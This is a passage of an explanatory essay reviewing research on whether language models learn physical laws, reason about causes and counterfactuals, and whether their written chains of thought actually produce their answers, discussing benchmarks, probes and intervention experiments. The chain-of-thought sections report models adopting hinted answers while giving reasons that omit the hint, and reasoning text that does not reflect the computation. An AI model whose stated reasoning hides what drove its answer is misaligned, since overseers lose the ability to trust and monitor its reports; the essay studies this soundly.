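The obvious remedy is to give the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem and traced it to small errors that build up as the transformer continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the transformer to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

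The transformer still didn't represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues suspected that it could see too much of the past. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to find the next one, provided that the interval Δ*t* between them is short:

next ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The difference between two positions gives a planet's velocity, and its acceleration is the force divided by its mass. The researchers therefore trained transformers with access to different numbers of past positions, and used linear probes to look for forces and measurements of the ellipse, such as its axis lengths.

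| Past positions visible | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long context of past motion, the transformer represented the orbit as a curve to continue, as Kepler would have, but with a short context it represented forces, as Newton would have.

This counters the suggestion that transformers can't represent Newton's law, but much of the original finding still holds. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use such knowledge in a new task. And a transformer given only two positions can hardly predict a third without computing something close to the acceleration. Liu and colleagues got Newton's answer by removing the information that Kepler's method needs, and they knew what to remove because they already knew the law.

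Their result is also awkward for Hinton, because the transformer with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately. An ellipse fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. So in this case, pressure to predict well favoured the shallower account. Hinton could reply that the simulation was too simple, because each planet moved around its sun undisturbed, which makes Kepler's ellipses exactly right. If the planets pulled strongly on one another, ellipses would fail and better prediction might require forces. That seems plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

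### From small transformers to language models

These transformers share their basic design with language models, and most of them learned by predicting the next token. The experiments show that a network with this design and training can find the law behind its data, but is not guaranteed to. How often large language models find such laws is harder to say, because they differ from Othello-GPT in several important ways.

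Othello-GPT has 25 million weights for a single game, so it has room for a long list of local rules. A language model has more reason to use its weights efficiently, as Hinton argues. Its training text also includes Newton's law itself and explanations of how to use it. It can also write out intermediate steps, so it doesn't have to get from an orbit to a force in one pass.

There is less direct evidence about language models, and most of it is older. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its judgments about which further clues were possible matched in only about 21% of cases. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in the same year that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics",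 which is consistent with the two paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59.

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from a planet's orbit, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models had to guess what the numbers represented as well as apply the law. A physics student given the same prompt might also fail. The test covered only five solar systems, and stronger models have appeared since.

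Even a network that only plays Othello combines several methods, as Beckmann and Queloz say language models do. So a single experiment could settle whether a particular model has learned a particular law or a collection of shortcuts, but it couldn't settle this for every subject a language model deals with.

The test should use a law that can't have appeared in the model's original training data. For example, researchers could invent a universe in which gravity weakens as 1/*r*^2.5 and train an openly available language model on records of orbits there. In some runs the planets would move undisturbed, and in others they would pull on one another so strongly that no simple curve would fit their orbits. The researchers would then look for a representation of the force inside the network and edit it to see whether the predicted orbit changed to match. They would also have to fine-tune the same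 network on a few examples of new kinds of questions, such as what happens when the star's mass doubles. Li and colleagues found and edited such a representation for Othello, and Vafa and colleagues did something like the fine-tuning, but a convincing answer needs both in one network.

A study of Rubik's Cubes suggests how to connect them. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained some transformers only to predict moves and others to predict the state of the cube as well. The second group formed a more accurate internal record of the cube, which was also easier to steer, and then gained more from reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. Researchers could strengthen a language model's record of the invented force in the same way and then test its answers. If the model relies on the law, its answers to all the new questions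 should improve together, including those it has not practised. If it relies on shortcuts, it will need separate training for each question.

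## Can language models answer questions about causes and alternatives?

A language model that answers a causal question correctly may have worked out the answer or repeated it from its training data. To tell which, researchers need questions about interventions and counterfactuals whose answers nobody has written down, and these are hard to produce.

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models only repeat causal facts stated in their training text. Their example is that temperature falls with altitude. A scientist could infer this from thermometer readings in many towns and mountain ranges, but a language model doesn't need the readings, because Wikipedia states the conclusion. Zečević and colleagues see this as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, since text can state causal facts outright.

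They suggest that understanding means learning from the measurements, which reading the article doesn't involve. That seems too strict, since most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from what others wrote or told them. But the parrot claim, unlike Searle's Chinese room argument, implies a prediction. If a model is a parrot, it should answer correctly when its training text is right, repeat the text's mistakes, and fail when the text contains no answer.

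In the same year, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 picked out the cause from a pair of named variables 97% of the time and answered 92% of counterfactual questions correctly. These scores look like a rebuttal, but a model could do well on both tests by repeating patterns from its training text. The pairs came from a public collection that includes altitude and temperature, and the counterfactuals were about everyday matters, such as what would have happened if a woman had not opened a treasure chest.

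### Variables without names

One remedy is to remove any content a model could have memorized from its training data. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about variables labeled A, B, C and so on. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, states that no other variables are involved, and proposes a causal conclusion. The conclusion is valid only if it holds in every causal structure that would produce the listed correlations and independences.

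| What the question states | Causal pictures that fit | Does it follow that A directly causes C? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B each correlate with C, but not with each other | A → C ← B | Yes |
| All three correlate, but A and B are independent once we know C | A → C → B, or B → C → A, or A ← C → B | No |

In the first row, both arrows must point at C, because if C influenced A or B, then A and B would be correlated through C. The second row matches the barometer example, where A is the needle, B is the storm and C is the air pressure.

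All 17 models that Jin and colleagues tried did little better than guessing. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, report that GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of valid conclusions a model accepts with the share of its accepted conclusions that are valid. A program that called every conclusion valid would score about the same. A small model fine-tuned on the questions reached 92.0. But Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models failed when someone renamed the variables or rephrased the sentences, changes that wouldn't affect a person who understood why a conclusion followed.

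Part of the difficulty was organising the work. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) split each problem into the steps of a standard algorithm. The algorithm links every pair of variables, removes the links between variables that are independent of each other, and then works out the directions of the remaining links. Five models improved, and the improvement held when the variables were renamed. The models could evidently do more of the reasoning than their first scores suggested, although Sgouritsa and colleagues had supplied the method.

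Roy and Parbhoo claim to prove that the failure is fundamental, and that neither fine-tuning nor examples in the prompt can teach a model to separate causal pictures with nearly identical descriptions. However, their proof covers only "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features hardly change. Their motivating example is also a poor choice, because nobody could tell its chain (A → C → B) from its fork (A ← C → B) by observation. Both appear in the second row of the table, and the right response is to infer neither. Roy and Parbhoo also built a harder test, but its correct answer is always no, so a program that always said no would get full marks.

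### Numbers, and the patterns around them

CLadder, another test from 2023, gives a model the causal relationships and probabilities and checks whether it can calculate with them. Software generates ten kinds of yes-or-no questions, covering Pearl's three levels, and computes the answers. In a barometer problem of this style, the model would read that air pressure affects both the needle and the storm, and that the chance of a storm is 0.73 when the needle has fallen and 0.17 when it hasn't. It would then have to say whether pushing the needle down makes a storm more likely.

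Scores have risen steeply. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored about 92% on a sample of 100 questions. Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% on them, GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5.5, with reasoning, scored 94.7%.

Yet Clarke and colleagues doubt that the models are reasoning about causes at all. In many of the questions about interventions, one can find the right answer by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This shortcut confuses seeing with doing, and it gives the wrong answer about the barometer because 0.73 is more than 0.17, but it is nearly always right on CLadder's questions. A random forest, a simple program that takes a vote among many decision trees, scored 86.8% after Clarke and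 colleagues trained it on surface features such as the length of the question, the order of the numbers and the presence of certain phrases.

The researchers then deleted parts of the questions. Without the background and the causal picture, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the probabilities, the models had no way to calculate the answers, but they still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

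Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely saw CLadder's published questions in training and learned the patterns in them. But their results for two kinds of question don't fit this explanation well.

| System | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
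| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

Collider bias questions are about two things with a common effect, and the right answer is always that neither affects the other. Only the wording varies, so the random forest answers them all correctly. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned CLadder's patterns, it should have learned this one, but it scored only 69.7%. In the deterministic counterfactual questions, fixed rules determine what would have happened. The random forest does no better than guessing on these, but both reasoning models score above 93%, so they must be using something its features don't capture. They may have learned a subtler pattern, but a simpler explanation is that they followed the stated rules.

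These models beat chance even without the numbers, but this is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. A person who knew only that a question was about smoking and lung disease could often guess the answer too. Such a guess would come from memory, so the models probably mix remembered facts with calculation.

Clarke and colleagues' remaining evidence comes from *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions about chains of events with invented names such as "Ziklo". GPT-4o got 52.8% right when asked directly and 75.8% when the prompt led it through the steps of a causal analysis. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 50.3%, which is about chance, even when it could reason first. But *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.57% for GPT-5.5 on the same test.

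The prompts may explain the difference, since Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, as some models did in the original study. GPT-5.5 may have read the questions in a way that made the same answer seem right every time. It scored 94.0% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are similar questions, so its chance-level score here is weak evidence that it can't reason about deterministic counterfactuals.

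### Forty policy findings

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on 40 findings about the effects of policies, taken from peer-reviewed research in economics and social science. It sorted the findings by whether an informed layperson would expect them. Thirteen were obvious, such as that smaller classes help pupils, six were ambiguous, and 21 were counter-intuitive. The best-known counter-intuitive finding comes from Israeli day-care centres, where fining parents for collecting their children late led to more lateness.

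Each model answered each question ten times under five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. One prompt asked the question plainly. The others added an instruction to think step by step, the role of an experienced econometrician, a template to fill in, or a statement that some analysts believed the policy had no effect.

For 26 of the findings, the model had to choose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". On these, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy over the plain question by 26.7 percentage points for the obvious findings but by only 13.8 points for the counter-intuitive ones. Using Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, He argues that the model's first intuition steers its reasoning and that slow thinking only partly overcomes it.

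This account is plausible, but several of the study's other results count against it. On the counter-intuitive findings in this format, GPT-4.1 got 43.2%, but the strongest model, GPT-5.2, got 94.5%, almost exactly its score on all 26, so the weakness is not common to all language models. The categories are also uncertain. To check them, three people independently predicted the results, and their agreement was only fair, at 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

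With all the prompts combined, the models were about as accurate on the obvious findings (68.2%) as on the counter-intuitive ones (69.0%). If intuition were the main obstacle, the obvious findings should have been much easier.

The wording of the questions may also have caused errors. The model had to predict what would have happened *without* the policy, so the right answer about the fines is that lateness would have decreased. A model would answer "increase" if it wrongly predicted that fines reduce lateness, or if it started from the correct finding but didn't reverse it. When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the models' errors were "decrease", which fits either mistake. Reversing a known result is easier to get right when the steps are written out, and people can get it wrong too.

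The other 14 questions tell us even less. The models got 98.7% of them right, but the correct answer to every one was "no".

The study can't rule out recall either, because He chose findings prominent enough to be in the models' training data. He points out that the models were no more accurate on heavily cited findings, which seems to count against the parrot view. But a model may have read all 40 findings, and 40 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. When the fifth prompt mentioned the doubtful analysts, accuracy on the three-way questions fell from 72% to 34.2%, about what guessing would achieve. This is clearer evidence of weakness, because someone who firmly understood why a policy worked would not give up that understanding so easily.

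### Open what-if questions

Nobody knows what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted, so a test of such questions has to judge the reasoning. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench from 220 what-if questions about science, history and society, which they rewrote from public sources such as Quora and an alternate history forum. GPT-5.5 did best of six models, with 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11%.

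The final score is the average of two others. For the process score, a language model breaks each answer into claims joined by causal links, then judges whether the answer's own text supports each link. Suppose an answer says that without smartphones fewer people would have used maps, and so more would have got lost. The model checks that the answer asserts this link in this direction, but not whether the link is true, so a clear but completely false answer could earn a perfect process score. The other score measures how well the answer meets a list of requirements written for the question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

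The judge was GPT-5.4, from the same family as the winner, so it might have been biased toward the winner. Wang and colleagues largely ruled this out by repeating the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5, which gave the same ranking and final scores that differed by 0.63 points on average.

It is harder to judge whether 64.62% is a poor score, because the judge was told to choose the lower mark when in doubt and there are no marks for human experts to compare it with. The breakdown of weak answers is more informative. Of GPT-5.5's answers with final scores below 60, about half had gaps in their causal chains, but only 14.5% drifted from the premise, for example by slipping back into the real world. For the other five models, 30% to 39% of such answers drifted. GPT-5.5 was therefore better at keeping an imagined change in place than at explaining every step that follows from it. However, people had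 discussed many of these questions online, so recall could have helped here too.

These are no longer the strongest models. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents that analyse data to answer causal questions. GPT-6 came first in one of its rankings and fourth in another, while GPT-5.5 came eleventh in both.

### Hidden numbers in computer programs

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests of counterfactual reasoning leave out its hardest part. In Joe's case, the hardest part is inferring from his actual salary what else affects his earnings. If a question states everything relevant, as CounterBench's questions do, we only have to change one thing and recompute, so the question is about an intervention.

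Vashishtha and colleagues restored the missing step with short computer programs. Suppose a program picks a hidden whole number *r* from 2 to 8, then returns *x* + *r* if *r* is less than 5 and *x* × *r* otherwise. It returned 60 for *x* = 10. What would it have returned for *x* = 20, with the same *r*? Adding could have given at most 14, so the program must have multiplied. That means *r* is 6, and the answer is 20 × 6 = 120. Anyone who already knew *r* could skip this inference and just run the program again.

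Strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were 25% to 40% less accurate when *r* was hidden than when the question revealed it. Often several values of *r* fitted, and the model had to give every possible answer. o4-mini did this 76.2% of the time on the simplest programs, but only 42.3% of the time on programs with several hidden numbers.

The researchers then trained smaller models on programs with simple if-else conditions. They trained one group on worked solutions that a stronger model had written, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct answers. The table shows how often one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave exactly the right set of answers.

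| Programs in the test | Before training | After worked solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer conditions | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning also improved the models on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as a catering bill with an unstated fee, although they had trained only on code. Training on worked solutions did not help with these problems. The reinforcement learning result is some of the best evidence against the parrot view as a claim about what language models could ever do. The answers depend on randomly assembled programs, so a model could hardly have read them, and what it learned carried over to a different kind of problem. But the skill is far from general, since accuracy on while loops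 was only 8.1%. Vashishtha and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to faulty calculation rather than a faulty strategy.

Lin and colleagues use a weaker test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A model solves a problem, solves it again with one fact changed, then changes the fact back and solves it a third time. If the model is consistent, its third answer matches its first. For example, six boxes of four rolls hold 24 rolls, six boxes of five hold 30, and changing the five back to four should give 24 again. More accurate models were not always more consistent. On a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, most of the small models they tried were right more often than they were consistent, as we would expect if they had memorised some of the answers.

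But consistency is also easy to fake. A model that ignored both changes and answered 24 each time would pass, as would one that copied its first answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of copying and suggest running the three steps separately so that the model can't see its first answer when it gives the third.

### What would rule out recall

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the software that generates a test private, or at least comparing language models with a simple program trained on whatever data are public. Those are sensible precautions, but the weaknesses of the other tests point to further requirements:

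- The causal system should be new, and its variables should have names that suggest nothing about what affects what.
- Some questions should come in pairs with the same observed frequencies but different causal pictures, like the barometer and its rival. A model that confuses seeing with doing will then get one of each pair wrong.
- Counterfactual questions should include a hidden factor that the model has to infer from what happened.
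- Correct answers should be evenly balanced, and a program that looks only at surface features should do no better than chance.
- Some questions should lack a necessary fact, and the right response to these should be that nobody could know.

The programs with hidden numbers meet several of these requirements, but they state all the rules in advance. A language model that solves them can follow a causal model it has been given, which takes more than repeating text but less than finding a causal model itself. To test whether it can find one, researchers would have to hide the rules as well and let the language model choose its own experiments.

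## Does the written chain of thought produce the answer?

When Quanta Magazine asked Melanie Mitchell what researchers know about chain-of-thought reasoning, she said that writing out steps improves a language model's results, but that the text may not reflect what goes on inside the model, and that much of it can be removed without harming the results. A model solving a problem about a hidden number, for example, usually writes out its working first. This working may not record how the model reached its answer, though readers naturally assume it does.

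People often confuse three questions: whether writing steps raises accuracy, whether the particular steps cause the answer, and whether the text describes the computation behind the answer. A student might do better in exams after filling a page with doodles because drawing calms the nerves, even though the content of the doodles didn't lead to any answer. Another student's private shorthand might lead to the right answer but be meaningless to a reader. Claude explained 36 + 59 by carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but not how it did the sum.

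### Two routes to the answer

When a transformer produces its answer, attention can draw on the question as well as on the text written since. Information can therefore take two routes:

question → text → answer

question → answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses these routes to define a faithful text as one that is sufficient, complete and necessary. A text is sufficient if someone who saw only the text could predict the answer, complete if the question adds nothing about the answer that the text leaves out, and necessary if a different text would have led to a different answer. A model that already has its answer and then writes a derivation of it produces a text that is sufficient but not necessary. If a hint in the question changes the answer while the text stays almost the same, the text isn't complete.

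Researchers have to intervene on a chain of thought to establish that it was necessary for the answer. Reading it isn't enough, just as watching a barometer can't establish that the needle causes storms. Suppose that in the problem about the ship's water, the model writes "12 × 9 = 108" and then "340 − 108 = 232".

| What the researcher does | Answer if it comes through the text | Answer if it comes straight from the question |
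|---|---|---|
| Cuts the text off at the start and demands an answer | Often wrong | 232 |
| Changes 108 to 118 and lets the model continue from there | 222 | 232 |
| Replaces the text with dots, or with the working for another problem | Often wrong | 232 |

None of these tests is conclusive. A model might read the altered step and correct 118 to 108, which would look as if it had ignored the step. If the text gives 108 twice, changing one of them may not affect the answer. And if a researcher deletes the multiplication but leaves "340 − 108 = 232" in place, the answer will stay the same, even though the model might not have written that line without the multiplication. This last problem affects several well-known results.

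Measurements taken inside the network can also mislead. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's text acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and the text of a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. An obvious way to measure how much the answer depends on the text is to block attention from the answer to the text and see how far the answer shifts. This measure ranked the two models in the wrong order, but a measure of how sensitive the answer was to each word of the text ranked them correctly.

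### Professors' hints and rows of dots

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a remark that some authority favoured option C. Models tended to adopt the suggested answer and then gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the cue. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted chains of thought, and found that models often settled on an answer before they had finished reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models also tended to leave out misleading cues, disclosing a hint they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases.

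Quanta Magazine describes a more extreme replacement from 2024, when researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. One of them, William Merrill, had also worked out how much computing power written steps add. A dot records no result, so any benefit most likely comes from the extra positions at which the network can compute before it answers.

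Later models can use dots too. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3 got 54% of one set of addition questions right when it answered immediately, and about 72% when 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters came first. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, could write the filler itself. With its ordinary reasoning switched off, it solved 28.7% of a set of simultaneous equations, compared with 39.2% in the attempts where it produced 25 dots first and 45.8% where it counted to 25 first. But scrambled numbers and letters helped DeepSeek about ten percentage points less than the same symbols in order, so the extra positions can't fully explain the improvement.

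*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that filler didn't help on an arithmetic task where the model scored almost zero, and didn't match ordinary written steps on any task. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that blank tokens didn't help transformers track longer sequences. In the 2026 paper, some kinds of filler also seemed to work partly by changing the model's style of answering. Part of the benefit of writing steps is therefore unrelated to their meaning, but the gap between filler and written steps suggests that much of the benefit does depend on it.

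### Mazes with the wrong working

The best-known experiment against taking a chain of thought at face value comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. They chose mazes because a standard search method, A*, solves them in steps a computer can check. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the shortest possible distance still to go. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the A* search and the path.

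The researchers trained three networks on 500,000 examples each. The first network's examples had no search records, and the second's had correct ones. The third's had shuffled records, so each maze came with the search through some other maze. The table gives the networks' results on new mazes of the same kind.

| Search records in training | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid record | Mazes solved after reinforcement learning |
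|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% |

The third network wrote a long search that didn't match the maze it was given, and then solved that maze. On a second kind of maze, with open caves, networks trained on the wrong records did better still, with 89.1% against 56.2%. So a text can greatly improve a model's answers without being logically connected to them.

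The third network had never seen a relevant record, so it had to learn to get the path straight from the maze. Popular accounts can give the impression that the researchers instead swapped the records in a finished model, and that it still worked. The third network's search record probably served as a very long row of dots. We can infer little from this about how the second network solved its mazes, since two systems can get similar scores by different methods, as LOOK-UP and EQUATION did. The second network may well have relied on its record. If so, a mistake in the record would have spoiled the path, which could be why it did slightly worse.

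Valmeekam and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of right and wrong records, and accuracy dropped when the mixture was closer to even. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. But a network that uses its records should also lose accuracy when some of them are unreliable.

Their results on reinforcement learning are harder to dismiss. They took the network trained on correct records of the cave-like mazes and rewarded it only for correct paths, which is the kind of training that produces reasoning models. The share of mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The checker is strict, since one impossible move makes a whole record invalid, but the training still made valid records less common among correct solutions.

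### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

Models trained on ordinary text don't write checkable search records, so researchers have looked for steps that make no difference to the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in one step at a time, asked the model for its answer at that point, and measured how likely it was to give its original answer. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those altered too. A step's score is

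½ (|*p*₁ − *p*₂| + |*p*₃ − *p*₄|),

where each *p* is the probability of the original answer. Nothing is altered for *p*₁ and only the step itself for *p*₂. Only the earlier steps are altered for *p*₃, and both for *p*₄. If the four values were 0.90, 0.88, 0.30 and 0.10, the score would be 0.11. Such a step hardly matters while the rest of the working is sound, but the model can fall back on it when the rest is damaged.

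Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Steps in which a model appeared to check its own work could be decorative too. Nemotron's accuracy barely fell when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but it fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on chains of thought shortened in this way. Its own chains of thought shrank from an average of 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

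These figures show that models write more than they need, but probably overstate how much, because the test measures a step's effect on the answer the model would give immediately. A step in which the model chooses a method might not change that answer, yet still determine everything the model writes next. The deletion experiment has the same weakness as the ship example, since an early step can contribute by making a later one possible.

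In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the chain of thought after each sentence in turn, without altering the text before the cut. Each time, they prompted the model for an answer and recorded its confidence. They tested three models on problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only the cases where writing steps had clearly helped.

Confidence in the answer usually rose in a jump rather than gradually. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After that sentence, which Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary, the answer hardly ever changed. Gemma 4 typically reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Both models then kept writing, often in words that suggested doubt or rechecking.

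The researchers then changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's text, either before or after the boundary. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. The comparison isn't quite fair, because for the first figure they also removed everything after the boundary, where the model might have recovered. But the text before the boundary clearly affected the answer. The model often became confident of one wrong answer after another before settling on its final one, and separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong answers.

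Text after the boundary can still be useful. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but it is worth doing if it would have caught an error. When the researchers changed half the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of cases, so the answer still depended to some extent on that text.

### Interventions with a known target

If a researcher damages a reasoning step and the answer changes, the damage may simply have confused the model. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) dealt with this by working out in advance which wrong answer each intervention should produce.

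Their problems used invented names. A model might read that Blick's teacher is Norv and that Norv's neighbour is Tamsel, among many other facts. When asked for the neighbour of Blick's teacher, it writes "Norv" as its first step and then answers "Tamsel". In a second version, Blick's teacher is Dray, whose neighbour is Ulbo. The researchers ran the model on the second version, copied its internal activity at the word "Dray", and inserted it at the word "Norv" in the first run. The written text didn't change. If the model now answered "Ulbo", the written step had carried information about Blick's teacher into the answer.

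| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer switched to the predicted one after copying activity | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Answer switched after editing the written word | 88.2% | 67.6% |

Inserting the activity at a random place in Qwen3-4B's text switched the answer to the predicted one only 11.3% of the time. Changing the original fact inside the network did this 83% of the time, so the written step had nearly as much influence as the fact it came from.

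This is some of the best evidence that a written chain of thought can produce the answer, as it appears to. But the task was designed to test this, and the models were small and had been told to write down every step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also conclude that the usual method, editing the text, overstates how much a model uses its steps. They may be right, but they inserted activity at only one layer at a time, so they may have missed information carried by other layers. The true figure for Qwen3-4B could lie between the results of the two methods.

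### Sixteen commercial models

Researchers outside the company cannot copy activity inside a closed model, so Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a test that needs only the model's replies. They asked 16 models to think step by step about tasks including film reviews, school mathematics and medical questions. They then removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and measured how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model each sentence alone to see if it was enough to recover the answer.

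Most models' answers hardly depended on any one sentence of their written reasoning. Removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on a film review 0.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's answer to a medical question 1.7% of the time. Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% in mathematics with written steps and 2% without them, yet removing a single sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. By contrast, removing a sentence changed about 88% of the answers OpenAI's o4-mini gave on both reviews and mathematics, and more than 90% of the DeepSeek-R1 models' answers in mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes models use their steps.

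The high figures are doubtful. When o4-mini was given a film review and one sentence of its reasoning, it recovered its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing between the two possible verdicts would have recovered it about half the time. The most likely explanation is that most of its replies contained no verdict that the researchers' software could read, and that the software counted these as changed answers. The same fault would inflate the 88%. Basu and Chakraborty found and corrected one error of this sort in the program that read answers about news topics, and Claude's necessity on that task fell from 73% to 3.5%.

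OpenAI has not published its reasoning models' raw chains of thought since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. Another problem with Basu and Chakraborty's test is therefore that the sentences they removed from o4-mini's replies must have come from the explanation it gives users, and the model could reason again in private each time they asked.

The low necessity scores are more reliable, because unreadable replies can only push necessity up. But they are also less surprising, because the model still had the question and all the other sentences, often including one that stated the conclusion. A low score means that no single sentence was indispensable, but the model may still have used all of them.

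### Steps that look important

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) investigated how well readers can tell from the words alone which steps in a chain of thought matter. They let a model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. This method leaves the text intact and counts any influence a step has through later steps.

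In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it led the model to find a sign error, though both remarks look equally useful. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps, and the models did better than a simple baseline but well below what was possible. Special training helped a good deal on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on those that ended in a right one.

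Du and colleagues add that larger models, and those that think for longer, do better mainly because more problems are "effectively solved" before the response begins. Their measurements don't quite support this. A high chance of success at the start means that the model will probably succeed if it writes out its steps, not that it could answer without them. By the same measure, "12 × 9 = 108" would count as unimportant if the model wrote it in every attempt, even if the answer depended on it. The method is good at finding turning points, but it can't distinguish predictable steps that the answer depends on from those that make no difference.

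People are also poor at judging which sentences in a chain of thought affect later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 graduates chains of thought about school arithmetic and asked which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and not on the sentence that gave the length of the sprints. Without that earlier sentence, the length was still in the question, while the remark about breaking things down affected only what the model wrote next. The participants wrongly assumed that the model's sentences depend on one another as the sentences of an argument do, though they may have understood the arithmetic.

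### How unused steps arise in training

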